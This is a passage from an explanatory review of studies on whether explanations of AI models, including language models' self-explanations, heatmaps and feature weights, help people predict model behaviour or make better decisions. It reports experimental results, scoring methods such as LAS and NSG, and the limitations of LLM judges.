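The model overpriced the last two apartments, which were unusual, because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights corrected its price less than people who could not, by about 0.2 standard deviations. In a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, the difference was about 0.3 standard deviations. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with any of the models estimated its price less accurately than people with no model, and seeing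 the weights made their estimates even less accurate.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people who saw the weights had too much to look at, so they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. Two further experiments support this. In one, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see its weights then corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the other, the researchers added a note that the apartments were unusual, and participants who saw the weights did almost as well as those who didn't.

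### Adjusting a score for leakage

Hiding explanations during the test prevents leakage, but this is less practical for written reasons, which usually concern a single answer. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) left the reasons visible and corrected the score for leakage. They replaced the person with T5, a language model they trained to predict another model's answers.

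T5 predicts each answer three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, it counts as leaking. The score is then

$$\mathrm{LAS}=\frac{\mathrm{LAS}_0+\mathrm{LAS}_1}{2},\qquad \mathrm{LAS}_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\Bigl(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i,\hat e_i]-\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i]\Bigr)$$

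Here *k<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if explanation *i* leaks and 0 if it doesn't, and *n<sub>k</sub>* is the number of explanations in group *k*. The first term in the brackets is 1 if T5 predicts the model's answer correctly from the input *x<sub>i</sub>* and the explanation *ê<sub>i</sub>*, and 0 otherwise. The second term is defined the same way, but with the input alone.

Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak.

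| Explanations | Number | Right from input alone | Right from both | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 80 | +25 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −10 points |

Without the correction, the explanations seem to raise accuracy from 72% to 90%, a gain of 18 points. The adjusted score is 7.5, the plain average of a 25-point gain for the 80 explanations that leak the answer and a 10-point loss for the 20 that don't. Because both groups count equally, the adjusted score can show that the explanations help mainly by giving away the answer.

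The correction matters in practice because even human explanations usually leak. About 85% of them leaked on common-sense questions, and about 97% on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, as estimated using T5. At 97%, half of the score depends on only 3% of the explanations, which makes the score less reliable.

Three of the researchers did the same prediction task as T5 on 600 cases to check whether T5 is a good substitute for people. Their judgements about leakage agreed fairly well with T5's (a correlation of 0.53), but their scores for individual explanations agreed much less (0.29). Mechanical Turk workers rated the quality of explanations, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

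### Where the gains were largest

The experiments used different baselines, so their gains are not directly comparable.

| Experiment | Participants | Compared with | Explanation visible in the test? | Gain in predicting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alqaraawi and colleagues | 64 | No maps | No | 5.6 points |
| Colin and colleagues | 723 | No heatmap | No | Up to 21 points for huskies and 10 for leaves, none for foxes |
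| Labarta and colleagues | 139 | Chance | Yes | 3 to 20 points |
| Kim and colleagues, birds | 50 per study | Chance | Yes | 5 to 44 points |
| Arora and colleagues | 173 | No highlights | No | None significant |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, first experiment | 1,250 | Other displays of the model | Yes | About 0.9 standard deviations with two visible weights |

The evidence is strongest for the effect of the number of features, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied it while keeping the model's predictions the same. People predicted the model best when they saw two weights and worst when they saw eight. The husky network is similarly simple, since anyone who has noticed that it relies on snow can predict much of its behaviour from the background.

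The 21-point gain for huskies came from a network with a deliberate bias that people could see. The fox network was also wrong about half the images, so frequent mistakes alone do not make heatmaps useful. Developers therefore have more reason to use heatmaps to look for a visible shortcut than to explain why a network confuses classes that look alike.

Global explanations have an obvious advantage on new inputs, and Arora and colleagues' global word list produced the only clear gain in their test. But Colin and colleagues' heatmaps were local, and people still learned from them on the husky and leaf images. A local explanation may be enough when the same cause recurs across inputs. That would also fit the gain Hase and Bansal found with LIME on income data, which listed the same kinds of facts for every person.

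It is harder to tell whether showing explanations side by side helps. Kim and colleagues' participants identified the network's choice well above chance from four Grad-CAM heatmaps, but did worse with BagNet's. None of these experiments asked the same question with the same explanations shown both side by side and one at a time, so the good results with Grad-CAM may be due more to the heatmaps than to the layout.

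## Do language models' own explanations help people predict them?

Most of the explanations in those experiments came from a separate method that scored words, pixels or facts. A large language model can also write reasons for its own answers, and these self-explanations are easier to read than a heatmap. They may be a poor account of how the model reached its answer, because a fluent model can write convincing reasons for almost anything. But they could still be useful if reading a model's reasons for one answer helped people predict its answer to a related question.

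Hong and Roth (2026) tested this with 28 volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* In one case, GPT-4 had answered "no" to the question "Can you substitute the pins in a bowling alley lane with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars?" Participants had to predict what it would answer if the Oscars were altered to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. They first saw only the original question and answer, and later also saw GPT-4's explanation.

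GPT-4 had explained that Oscars and bowling pins differ in shape, weight and purpose, and that bowling would probably damage the Oscars. The alteration removes the differences in shape and weight, but an altered Oscar is still an award that a bowling ball could damage. To predict the new answer, a reader needs to know which objection was decisive, and the explanation doesn't rank them.

### Precision, generality and plausibility

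This kind of test follows Chen and colleagues' 2023 study, *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, which scored explanations on precision and generality. Precision is how often the model's answers to follow-up questions match what a reader would infer from the explanation. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it doesn't, the explanation loses precision. Generality is how varied the follow-up questions covered by the explanation are.

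Chen and colleagues found that the explanations of GPT-4 and other language models of the time had low precision. Precision also did not correlate with plausibility (how convincing people find an explanation). Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make the model easier to predict.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid two drawbacks of precision as a measure of usefulness. Precision doesn't show how well the reader would have predicted the answer without the explanation, and it can depend on beliefs that the explanation never mentions. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, a reader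 has to guess what it believes a dollar bill weighs.

### A two-point gain for people

Hong and Roth took their questions from StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They picked 50 questions and used seven follow-ups for each. Three language models each wrote one, after being told to ask something whose answer could be guessed confidently. The other four were specific changes to the original question, such as replacing "all" with "some".

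The volunteers were students, most of whom used language models frequently. They predicted GPT-4's answer to each follow-up, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and wrote a sentence or two about how they decided. The table gives their accuracy, based on 100 predictions per row in each round.

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
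| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| An "if" clause that removes an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| One or two added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| A synonym or broader term for a key word | 76% | 80% |
| A stronger or weaker quantity word | 82% | 84% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain of two points is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth report no significance test. If we treat the two rounds as separate sets of 700 independent predictions, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −3 to +7 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

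That calculation is rough because people predicted answers to the same questions in both rounds. A better test would count the predictions that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. A net gain of 14 would be significant if fewer than about 50 predictions had changed in total, but Hong and Roth don't give that number. Even this test would overstate the gain's significance, because 28 people made all the predictions and the 350 follow-ups came from 50 original questions. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, no group repeated the task without explanations, so practice alone could account for a small gain.

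Hong and Roth write in their abstract that self-explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy for both LLM judges and humans". This overstates the result for people, whose accuracy fell on the follow-ups written by GPT-3.5 and did not change on those written by Llama. In the results section, Hong and Roth call the improvements "modest and uneven", which is closer to what they found.

People's confidence changed much more than their accuracy when they saw the explanations. Their average confidence rating rose from 3.21 to 4.38, although they were still wrong more than a third of the time. A user who couldn't check the predictions would probably conclude that the explanations had helped a lot.

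The kind of follow-up question affected people's accuracy far more than the explanation did. People did best on the three kinds of edit that usually left the model's answer unchanged. In the full set of questions, the answer stayed the same 60% to 65% of the time after these edits, compared with about half the time after the others, so people could do fairly well on these edits by predicting the same answer again. On the questions with an "if" clause, such as the one about the altered Oscars, they scored 36%, which is worse than guessing and, with 100 predictions, unlikely to be due to chance. They seem to have misunderstood how GPT-4 handles hypothetical changes, and its explanations did little to correct this.

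### Explanations that persuade without informing

Judging by the participants' comments, self-explanations helped most when they contained a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. For example, one participant read in GPT-4's explanation that a national programme gives free or cheaper lunches to eligible American pupils, and used this to infer how GPT-4 would answer a question about whether few pupils are guaranteed lunch. In other cases, the explanation only confirmed what the participant already expected.

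Sometimes the explanation did not cover the condition that had changed. GPT-4 had qualified one answer with "if all conditions align", and the follow-up then changed the conditions, so one participant could no longer tell whether GPT-4 would say that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800. As with the altered Oscars, people can't tell how much weight the model gives to each of its reasons.

In the most worrying cases, people abandoned a correct prediction after reading a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. For example, after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. The inference is sensible, but Hong and Roth present the explanation as persuasive without being informative about GPT-4's next answer. They chose these cases as illustrations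 and don't report how often each kind occurred, but harmful cases like this would help explain why people's confidence rose so much more than their accuracy.

### Why language-model judges gained more

Hong and Roth also ran the test with two language models, GPT-3.5 and the more capable GPT-4.1, making the predictions in place of people. Explanations raised the average accuracy of GPT-3.5 by 30 to 32 points and that of GPT-4.1 by about 15 points, compared with two points for people.

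Much of this difference comes from the rules of the test. A judge could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as an error, whereas people had to answer yes or no every time. An explanation that only makes a judge more willing to answer therefore raises the judge's accuracy, because even random answers are right half the time.

We can separate the two effects using the published results. These figures are averages over the seven kinds of follow-up when GPT-4.1 read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning. The last row gives the accuracy we would expect if a coin flip had replaced every refusal.

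| GPT-4.1 as judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 64.1% | 81.3% | 17.2 points |
| Correct, counting refusals as errors | 54.0% | 69.9% | 15.9 points |
| Correct when it answered | 84.0% | 85.8% | 1.8 points |
| Correct, with coin flips for refusals | 72.0% | 79.3% | 7.3 points |

When the judge has to answer every question, as people did, the gain falls from 15.9 points to 7.3, which is still more than people gained. GPT-4.1 may be better than people at using the reasoning, or it may have more in common with GPT-4 than people do, since the same company trained both. The comparison is not exact, because the judges also worked through the whole set of questions and people only a small part of it.

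The judges were also poor substitutes for individual people. On the questions people had answered, GPT-3.5 matched their predictions 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. GPT-4.1 matched them 56.6% of the time, with or without explanations. Random guesses would match 50% of the time, so a judge's prediction was only weak evidence of what a person would predict.

### Normalized simulatability gain

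Mayne and colleagues provide the most favourable evidence for self-explanations. They tested 18 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the most capable models at the end of 2025. The questions came from seven datasets, most of them about health, employment or money. For example, a model might read a description of a patient, decide whether the patient has heart disease, and explain why.

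Researchers often create altered questions by inserting words or asking a language model for variations, but the results can be unrealistic. Mayne and colleagues instead took each follow-up question from the same dataset as the original and made sure the two differed in at most two facts, such as age and blood pressure. They collected 7,000 such pairs.

A second model, the predictor, had to guess the first model's answer to the follow-up, once without the explanation and once with it. A gain of ten points is more impressive if the predictor was already right 80% of the time than if it was right 60% of the time, because there were fewer errors to correct. Mayne and colleagues therefore divided the gain by the largest gain possible and called the result normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

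$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

For GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, which gives an NSG of 34.7%. An NSG of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative NSG would mean the explanations made predictions worse.

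Every model's explanations improved predictions on average. NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Accuracy itself rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Very small models wrote less helpful explanations, but above a modest size, larger models did not consistently do better.

NSG varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas in which a car must hit one of two groups of people. For six of the smaller models, explanations of their moral choices made predictions significantly worse. In one dilemma, the car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. But it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women, so its explanation was misleading. Among the models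 for which Mayne and colleagues report a figure, 5.8% to 15.1% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong.

All five predictors were language models, and no people took part. The gain also depended on which model made the predictions.

| Predictor | Without explanations | With explanations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 points |
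| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 points |

The two strongest predictors gained less than half as much as the other three. Their gains were also smaller as a share of the room they had to improve, at about 24% compared with about 33% to 36% for the others.

Part of the benefit came from correcting the predictors' bias towards expecting a change of facts to change the answer. When the answer stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without explanations and 18.2% with them. People may not share this bias. Hong and Roth's participants often assumed that the model would repeat its answer, and explanations that mainly make people less likely to expect a change would be of little use to them.

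### Would another model's explanation do as well?

An explanation could help a predictor by giving information about the particular model, or just by reminding the predictor which facts matter for the task. To separate these effects, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
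|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, self-explanations helped more than another model's explanations, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG, and none of the intervals for these differences included zero. Predictors were right about 72% of the time before seeing any explanation, so these differences amount to only about half a percentage point to just over one percentage point of accuracy. Another model's explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit of self-explanations.

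Mayne and colleagues attribute the difference to privileged self-knowledge, which is information a model has about its own decisions that an outside model lacks. Some models could draw on private reasoning they produced before answering, but the Gemma 3 models showed an advantage without such reasoning.

A model could produce this result without inspecting its own workings, however. Suppose a model has learned to give cholesterol more weight than other models do. This would affect both its diagnoses and what it writes about heart disease, so its explanation would help people predict it even if the model had no access to how it made the first diagnosis. The outside model had also seen only one answer to the question it was explaining. If it had studied hundreds of the first model's answers, it might have written a more useful explanation than the first model did.

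The comparison also casts doubt on Mayne and colleagues' use of NSG as a measure of faithfulness. An explanation written by Claude can't be a record of how GPT-5.2 reached its answer, but such substitutes scored almost as well as models' own explanations. A high NSG therefore shows that an explanation is useful for prediction, and only the small difference in score between a model's own explanation and a substitute is specific to that model.

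*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a later study by Hong and Roth, supports the same conclusion. They tested three models that are small by current standards, with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model answered a question about a short encyclopaedia passage, and GPT-5 mini predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage. There were 1,204 such pairs of questions. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the model's answer exactly, apart from differences such as punctuation.

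| What GPT-5 mini saw in addition to the question and answer | Gain in exact matches |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 points |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 points |
| The most influential sentence and word | 8.1 to 8.9 points |
| The model's reasons, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 points |
| A language model's rewording of the sentence and word | 1.7 to 2.4 points |
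| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 points |

The influential words and sentences came from a feature-attribution method for language models. As in earlier experiments with highlighted words, a word by itself was almost useless, and making the evidence read more smoothly did not help. (Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is not strictly a post-hoc explanation, since it can influence the answer.)

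Hong and Roth then gave GPT-5 mini one model's step-by-step reasoning and had it predict another model's answer.

| Model to predict | Gain from its own reasoning | Gains from the other two models' reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0 points | 19.0 and 22.8 points |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4 points | 16.3 and 17.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.3 points | 20.1 and 21.8 points |

On average, a model's own reasoning added 21.5 points and another model's added 19.6, or 91% as much. Most of the gain therefore came from information about the passage and the questions, as Hong and Roth also conclude.

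The judge may have needed that information because it wasn't given the passage. Hong and Roth say it was, but their published instructions contain only the questions, the model's answer and the explanation. If those instructions are complete, any explanation that quoted or summarised the passage would have helped the judge answer other questions about it. This could be why step-by-step reasoning did so much better than reasons written afterwards, although Hong and Roth's earlier study found almost no difference between the two. It would also explain why even a random sentence from the passage raised exact matches for Llama by 4.5 points.

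Another of their tests supports this interpretation. They trained a smaller model to imitate each of the three models, then tested it on new questions, giving it the passage but no explanation. Training it on the influential sentences as well as the answers changed how well it imitated the models by only −1.0 to 0.2 points. Training it on step-by-step reasoning improved its imitation of Llama by 15.3 points and of Mistral by 3.3. So the reasoning probably contains something useful beyond quotations from the passage, but the amount varies a lot between models.

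### Judges that solve the task themselves

LLM judges can also do well in a simulation test without using the explanations. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using classifiers that sorted texts by topic, sentiment, emotion or profession. The explanations included important words, reasons written by a separate language model, and concepts (themes that a classifier appears to have learned), but no self-explanations by the classifiers. The study builds on ConSim, a 2025 method that uses LLM judges to compare concept explanations.

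In the simplest condition, a judge knew only the task and the names of the classes. It saw no examples of the classifier's predictions and no explanations, yet it predicted more than 70% of the classifier's outputs on several datasets. Half the test items were mistakes by the classifier, so a judge that always gave the true label would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, it had to match at least 40% of the mistakes:

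0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

A language model acting as the judge may misclassify the same texts as the classifier, even without any information about the classifier. Using equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, as Hase and Bansal did, therefore isn't enough to stop a judge from scoring well by simply classifying the texts itself.

Explanations added little to these scores. Three of the four judges scored slightly higher with explanations than with the same instructions alone, while the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, scored lower. Some clearly different explanations also did equally well. For a classifier that sorted biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", a dental degree. Another gave "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against "dentist". Both methods scored 71.2% on these biographies.

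Poché and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly classify each text themselves and adjust only slightly for the explanations. On IMDB film reviews, the judges' predictions matched the true label almost every time, whatever else they had seen. Telling the judges to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores. The clearest gains came on a dataset with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the judges could rely less on their own knowledge.

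ConSim introduced one remedy, which is to hide the class names. The judge has to predict "Class 0" or "Class 1" and can't know which is which until it has studied the examples and explanations. But this creates another form of leakage, because the explanations can reveal the hidden names. Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that only named the class, so that "Class 0" came with the concept "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier recognised surgeons, but it beat every real concept method. Once the judge knew what the labels meant, it could go back to classifying the texts itself. Removing the word "surgeon" from the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because "operating theatre" would also reveal the class.

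These judges had at most about 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning, so larger models might make better use of the explanations. They might also be better at solving the task without them.

### Can language models replace human participants?

With LLM judges, a researcher can run thousands of predictions in an afternoon, vary the explanations one at a time, and repeat the test whenever a new model comes out. Mayne and colleagues could not have used volunteers to test 18 models on 7,000 pairs. Their results are good evidence that self-explanations contain information that some reader could use.

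There is little direct evidence on whether people would use it, and what exists is discouraging. Hong and Roth's judges gained far more from explanations than their participants did, and the two groups often made different predictions. Hase and colleagues found a similar problem in 2020, when scores based on the language model T5 agreed only weakly with people's scores for the same explanations.

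Different judges can also give different results. When Hong and Roth repeated part of their later study with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the gain from Llama's step-by-step reasoning fell from 24.0 to 17.9 points, and the gain from the most influential sentence fell from 16.9 to 3.9. Step-by-step reasoning was the best explanation with both judges, so a broad ranking may hold when the judge changes. The size of a gain is much less dependable, and nobody can infer from it how much a person would benefit.

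Researchers who use LLM judges can rule out some of the false gains by making the judge answer every question, testing explanations written by another model, and including an explanation that only names the class. Poché and colleagues also recommend using several judges, including more of the model's mistakes, and choosing tasks that the judges can't easily solve from prior knowledge. These precautions help show whether an explanation contains information about the model, but even with all of them, a judge may still interpret the explanation differently from a person.

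Testing people directly is practical if the benefit is large. By the rule of thumb given earlier for Hase and Bansal's experiment, an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gain from Hong and Roth's starting accuracy of 61% requires about 380 independent predictions per group. A two-point gain requires about 9,500. Hong and Roth's 700 predictions per round were therefore too few to establish the small gain they observed, but enough to make it unlikely that GPT-4's explanations raised people's accuracy by close to the 15 points or more that the judges gained.

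## Can one tell in advance whether an explanation will improve decisions?

A proper test of whether an explanation improves decisions needs participants, a task with known answers and a comparison group that sees the model's answer without the explanation. Designers often use easier tests instead, such as asking users which explanation they prefer, measuring how well people or programs predict the model's answers, or scoring explanations with a formula. For this purpose, the easier tests are useful only if they identify the explanations that improve decisions.

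### Predicting the AI and deciding with its help

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared ratings and simulation scores with real decisions. They showed people 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI answered the same question, got 18 of the 24 meals right, and explained its answers in one of two ways.

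- **Examples.** Participants saw four other meals that the AI considered similar. The paper calls these explanations inductive, because the reader has to generalise from cases.
- **Ingredients.** Participants saw a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised. The paper calls these deductive, because the reader applies general facts to one case.

In the first experiment, 183 Mechanical Turk workers saw each meal's true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 other workers judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw only the AI's answer, and 65 saw the answer with an explanation. Everyone who saw explanations got examples for half the meals and ingredients for the other half.

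| | Examples | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI:** accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| **Judging the meal:** accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |

People who predicted the AI's decisions preferred the examples. People who made the decisions themselves preferred the ingredients, but they corrected significantly more of the AI's mistakes when they had examples. For instance, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, an error people could see by comparing the photographs. A designer who followed the decision-makers' preferences would have chosen the explanation that left them more prone to overreliance. In Hase and Bansal's experiment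 too, higher ratings of explanations did not reliably go with better predictions.

The evidence against simulation scores is weaker. People predicted the AI equally well with both explanations, and their overall accuracy in judging meals did not differ significantly. The simulation scores were therefore consistent with overall accuracy and failed to predict only the difference in accuracy when the AI was wrong. An experiment with only two explanations also can't show how closely simulation scores and decisions are related in general.

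The prediction task had a weakness. Participants knew the true answer, and the AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who ignored the explanations and always predicted that the AI would give the true answer would have scored 75%, 11 percentage points more than the participants did.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the results reversed because people paid different amounts of attention to the explanations. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI, but they can judge a meal after only glancing at the AI's answer. In a third study, 11 people judged meals in person while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the examples, as people had in the prediction task. The researchers think that talking about the explanations made these participants study them more closely. That is plausible, but none of the studies measured how closely people read the explanations.

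The decision experiment also found a benefit from explanations. People scored 46% alone, 68% with the AI's answer and 74% with the answer and an explanation. The published test of the difference between 68% and 74% (*p* = 0.02) treats every answer as independent, although each person gave 24. If answers from the same person had a correlation of just 0.05, *p* would be about 0.12. However, the researchers report that they repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

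*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) defends simulation as a minimum standard. It accepts that success on simulation tasks may not carry over to people's performance with an AI, but argues that an explanation is unlikely to improve decisions if it doesn't help people predict the AI. This is reasonable for explanations meant to show how a model behaves, but less convincing for explanations that help people check an answer. A reader can confirm Einstein's birthplace from a cited passage without being able to predict the model's answer to any other question. Being able to predict a model also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could predict a pricing model well used it no better.

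### Scoring heatmaps without participants

Developers often evaluate heatmaps with scores that need no human participants. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, checked three of these scores against the performance of 320 people. Each person saw photographs with the label and confidence given by ResNet-34, a neural network that classifies images, and judged whether the labels were correct. Some also saw a heatmap or three similar images with the same label.

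All three scores are based on the assumption that a good heatmap marks the object named by the label. One checks whether the brightest point falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object, and the other two measure how much the heatmap overlaps the box. For Grad-CAM heatmaps of everyday objects, the scores had correlations of 0.15 to 0.22 with people's accuracy on the same images, so each score accounted for less than 5% of the variation in accuracy. For dog breeds, and for a second kind of heatmap, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

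These correlations may be too low, because as few as two people judged some images with a given heatmap, and an average of two answers is mostly noise. They also come only from images the network labelled correctly, so they can't show whether the scores predict how well people catch mistakes.

The participants' results suggest a deeper problem with scoring an explanation by itself.

| What people saw besides the label | Everyday objects | Dog breeds |
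|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and extremal perturbation (another heatmap) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and a heatmap unrelated to the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Similar images helped people most with everyday objects, but for dogs they made people significantly less accurate than they were with the confidence score alone. Most people can see that one bird is not like three others, but can't tell two similar breeds of mountain dog apart. The ranking also depended on which dog images people saw. A third of the test images were adversarial, meaning that the researchers had altered them slightly to fool the network. When Nguyen and colleagues left those out and weighted the rest to match how often each kind occurs in practice, similar images helped most for dogs as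 well. No fixed score for similar images could have predicted all of these results.

### What an ideal reader could gain

Guo and colleagues therefore start by defining the decision. To use their method, a researcher must specify what is uncertain (whether a review is fake), the possible actions (flag it or leave it), the payoff for each action if the review is fake and if it is real, and the prior, which is the probability that the review is fake before anyone reads it.

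They then imagine an ideal reader who knows how often every possible piece of evidence goes with each truth. This reader works out the probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. If *V* is the evidence on the screen, *a* the action, *s* the truth and *u* the payoff, the ideal reader's average payoff is

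$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

Nobody who sees only the same evidence can do better on average. With no evidence except the prior, the ideal reader gets *R*<sub>∅</sub>.

Now let *X* be the review, *Ŷ* the predicted label and *Z* the explanation. A program computes the explanation from the review and the label, so a reader who has both could in principle compute it too. For the ideal reader, it adds nothing:

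$$R_{X,\hat Y,Z}=R_{X,\hat Y}$$

The label also adds nothing if the reader has everything the model used. So anyone who expects an explanation to help is assuming that real readers fail to use some of the information in front of them. The explanation may make that information easier to find or use.

Guo and colleagues use this ideal reader to define several quantities that a researcher can estimate.

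- The **theoretic value** is *R<sub>X</sub>* − *R*<sub>∅</sub>, the most that anyone could gain from reading the case. It is the same for every explanation, because it describes the task.
- The **independent value** is *R<sub>Z</sub>* − *R*<sub>∅</sub>, what the ideal reader would gain from the explanation alone.
- The **complementary value** is *R<sub>X</sub>* − *R<sub>A</sub>*, where *A* stands for the decisions that people make without the explanation. It measures how much useful information those decisions leave out. The explanation's own contribution is *R<sub>A,Z</sub>* − *R<sub>A</sub>*.
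- The **behavioural value** is the change in real people's average payoff when they get the explanation.

An invented example shows how these differ. Suppose that half of 100 hotel reviews are fake and that only two features matter: whether the writer uses "my" and whether the review describes the room.

| Kind of review | Genuine | Fake |
|---|---|---|
| "My", no room details | 6 | 34 |
| "My" and room details | 14 | 6 |
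| Neither | 14 | 6 |
| Room details, no "my" | 16 | 4 |

Each correct answer earns one point. Someone who knows only the prior gets 50 points. The ideal reader calls the first kind fake and the others genuine, which earns 34 + 14 + 14 + 16 = 78 points. The theoretic value is the difference, 28 points.

Suppose an explanation highlights "my" wherever it occurs. Of the 60 reviews with "my", 40 are fake, and of the 40 without it, 30 are genuine. An ideal reader who saw only the highlights would get 70 points, so the highlights have an independent value of 20.

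Suppose a participant has never thought about "my" and calls a review fake whenever it lacks room details. She also gets 70 points, which leaves a complementary value of 8. She would gain all 8 by combining the highlights with her own judgement, because she could then pick out the first kind of review. If the program highlighted room details instead, its independent value would again be 20, but the highlights would add nothing to her decisions because she already uses room details. If an experiment found that highlighting "my" raised her score from 70 to 73, the behavioural value would be 3 of the possible 8.

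Whether an explanation improves decisions also depends on the payoffs. Suppose that flagging a fake review earns one point, flagging a genuine one loses four, and leaving a review alone earns nothing. Flagging then raises the expected score only when a review is more than 80% likely to be fake. The word "my" and the lack of room details each make the probability 67%, but together they raise it to 85%. The highlights would therefore not improve the score by themselves. With them, someone who also looks for room details would flag 34 fakes and 6 genuine reviews, gaining 34 − 24 = 10 points.

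### Applying the framework to two earlier studies

Guo and colleagues reanalysed Lai and Tan's hotel reviews and Bansal and colleagues' beer and book reviews, counting one point for each correct answer. For hotel reviews, they estimate that the similar reviews and the heatmap each had an independent value of 40% to 50% of the theoretic value. Used well, the similar reviews could have raised people's accuracy by roughly 10 points beyond the predicted label, and the heatmap by roughly 15. Participants actually gained 8 and 10 points, respectively.

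For beer and book reviews, people already used most of the information in the explanations, so the explanations added almost nothing to what people had worked out without them. The only exception was highlights for the predicted answer in the book task, which by themselves had about half the theoretic value. Changes in accuracy were also small. The table gives them in percentage points, with 95% intervals, compared with showing the model's prediction and confidence.

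| Explanation | Books | Beer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the predicted answer | +1 (0 to 2) | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| Reasons for the top two answers | 0 (−1 to 1) | −2 (−3 to −1) |
| Adaptive | +1 (0 to 2) | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| Hand-picked passages | 0 (−1 to 1) | 0 (−1 to 1) |

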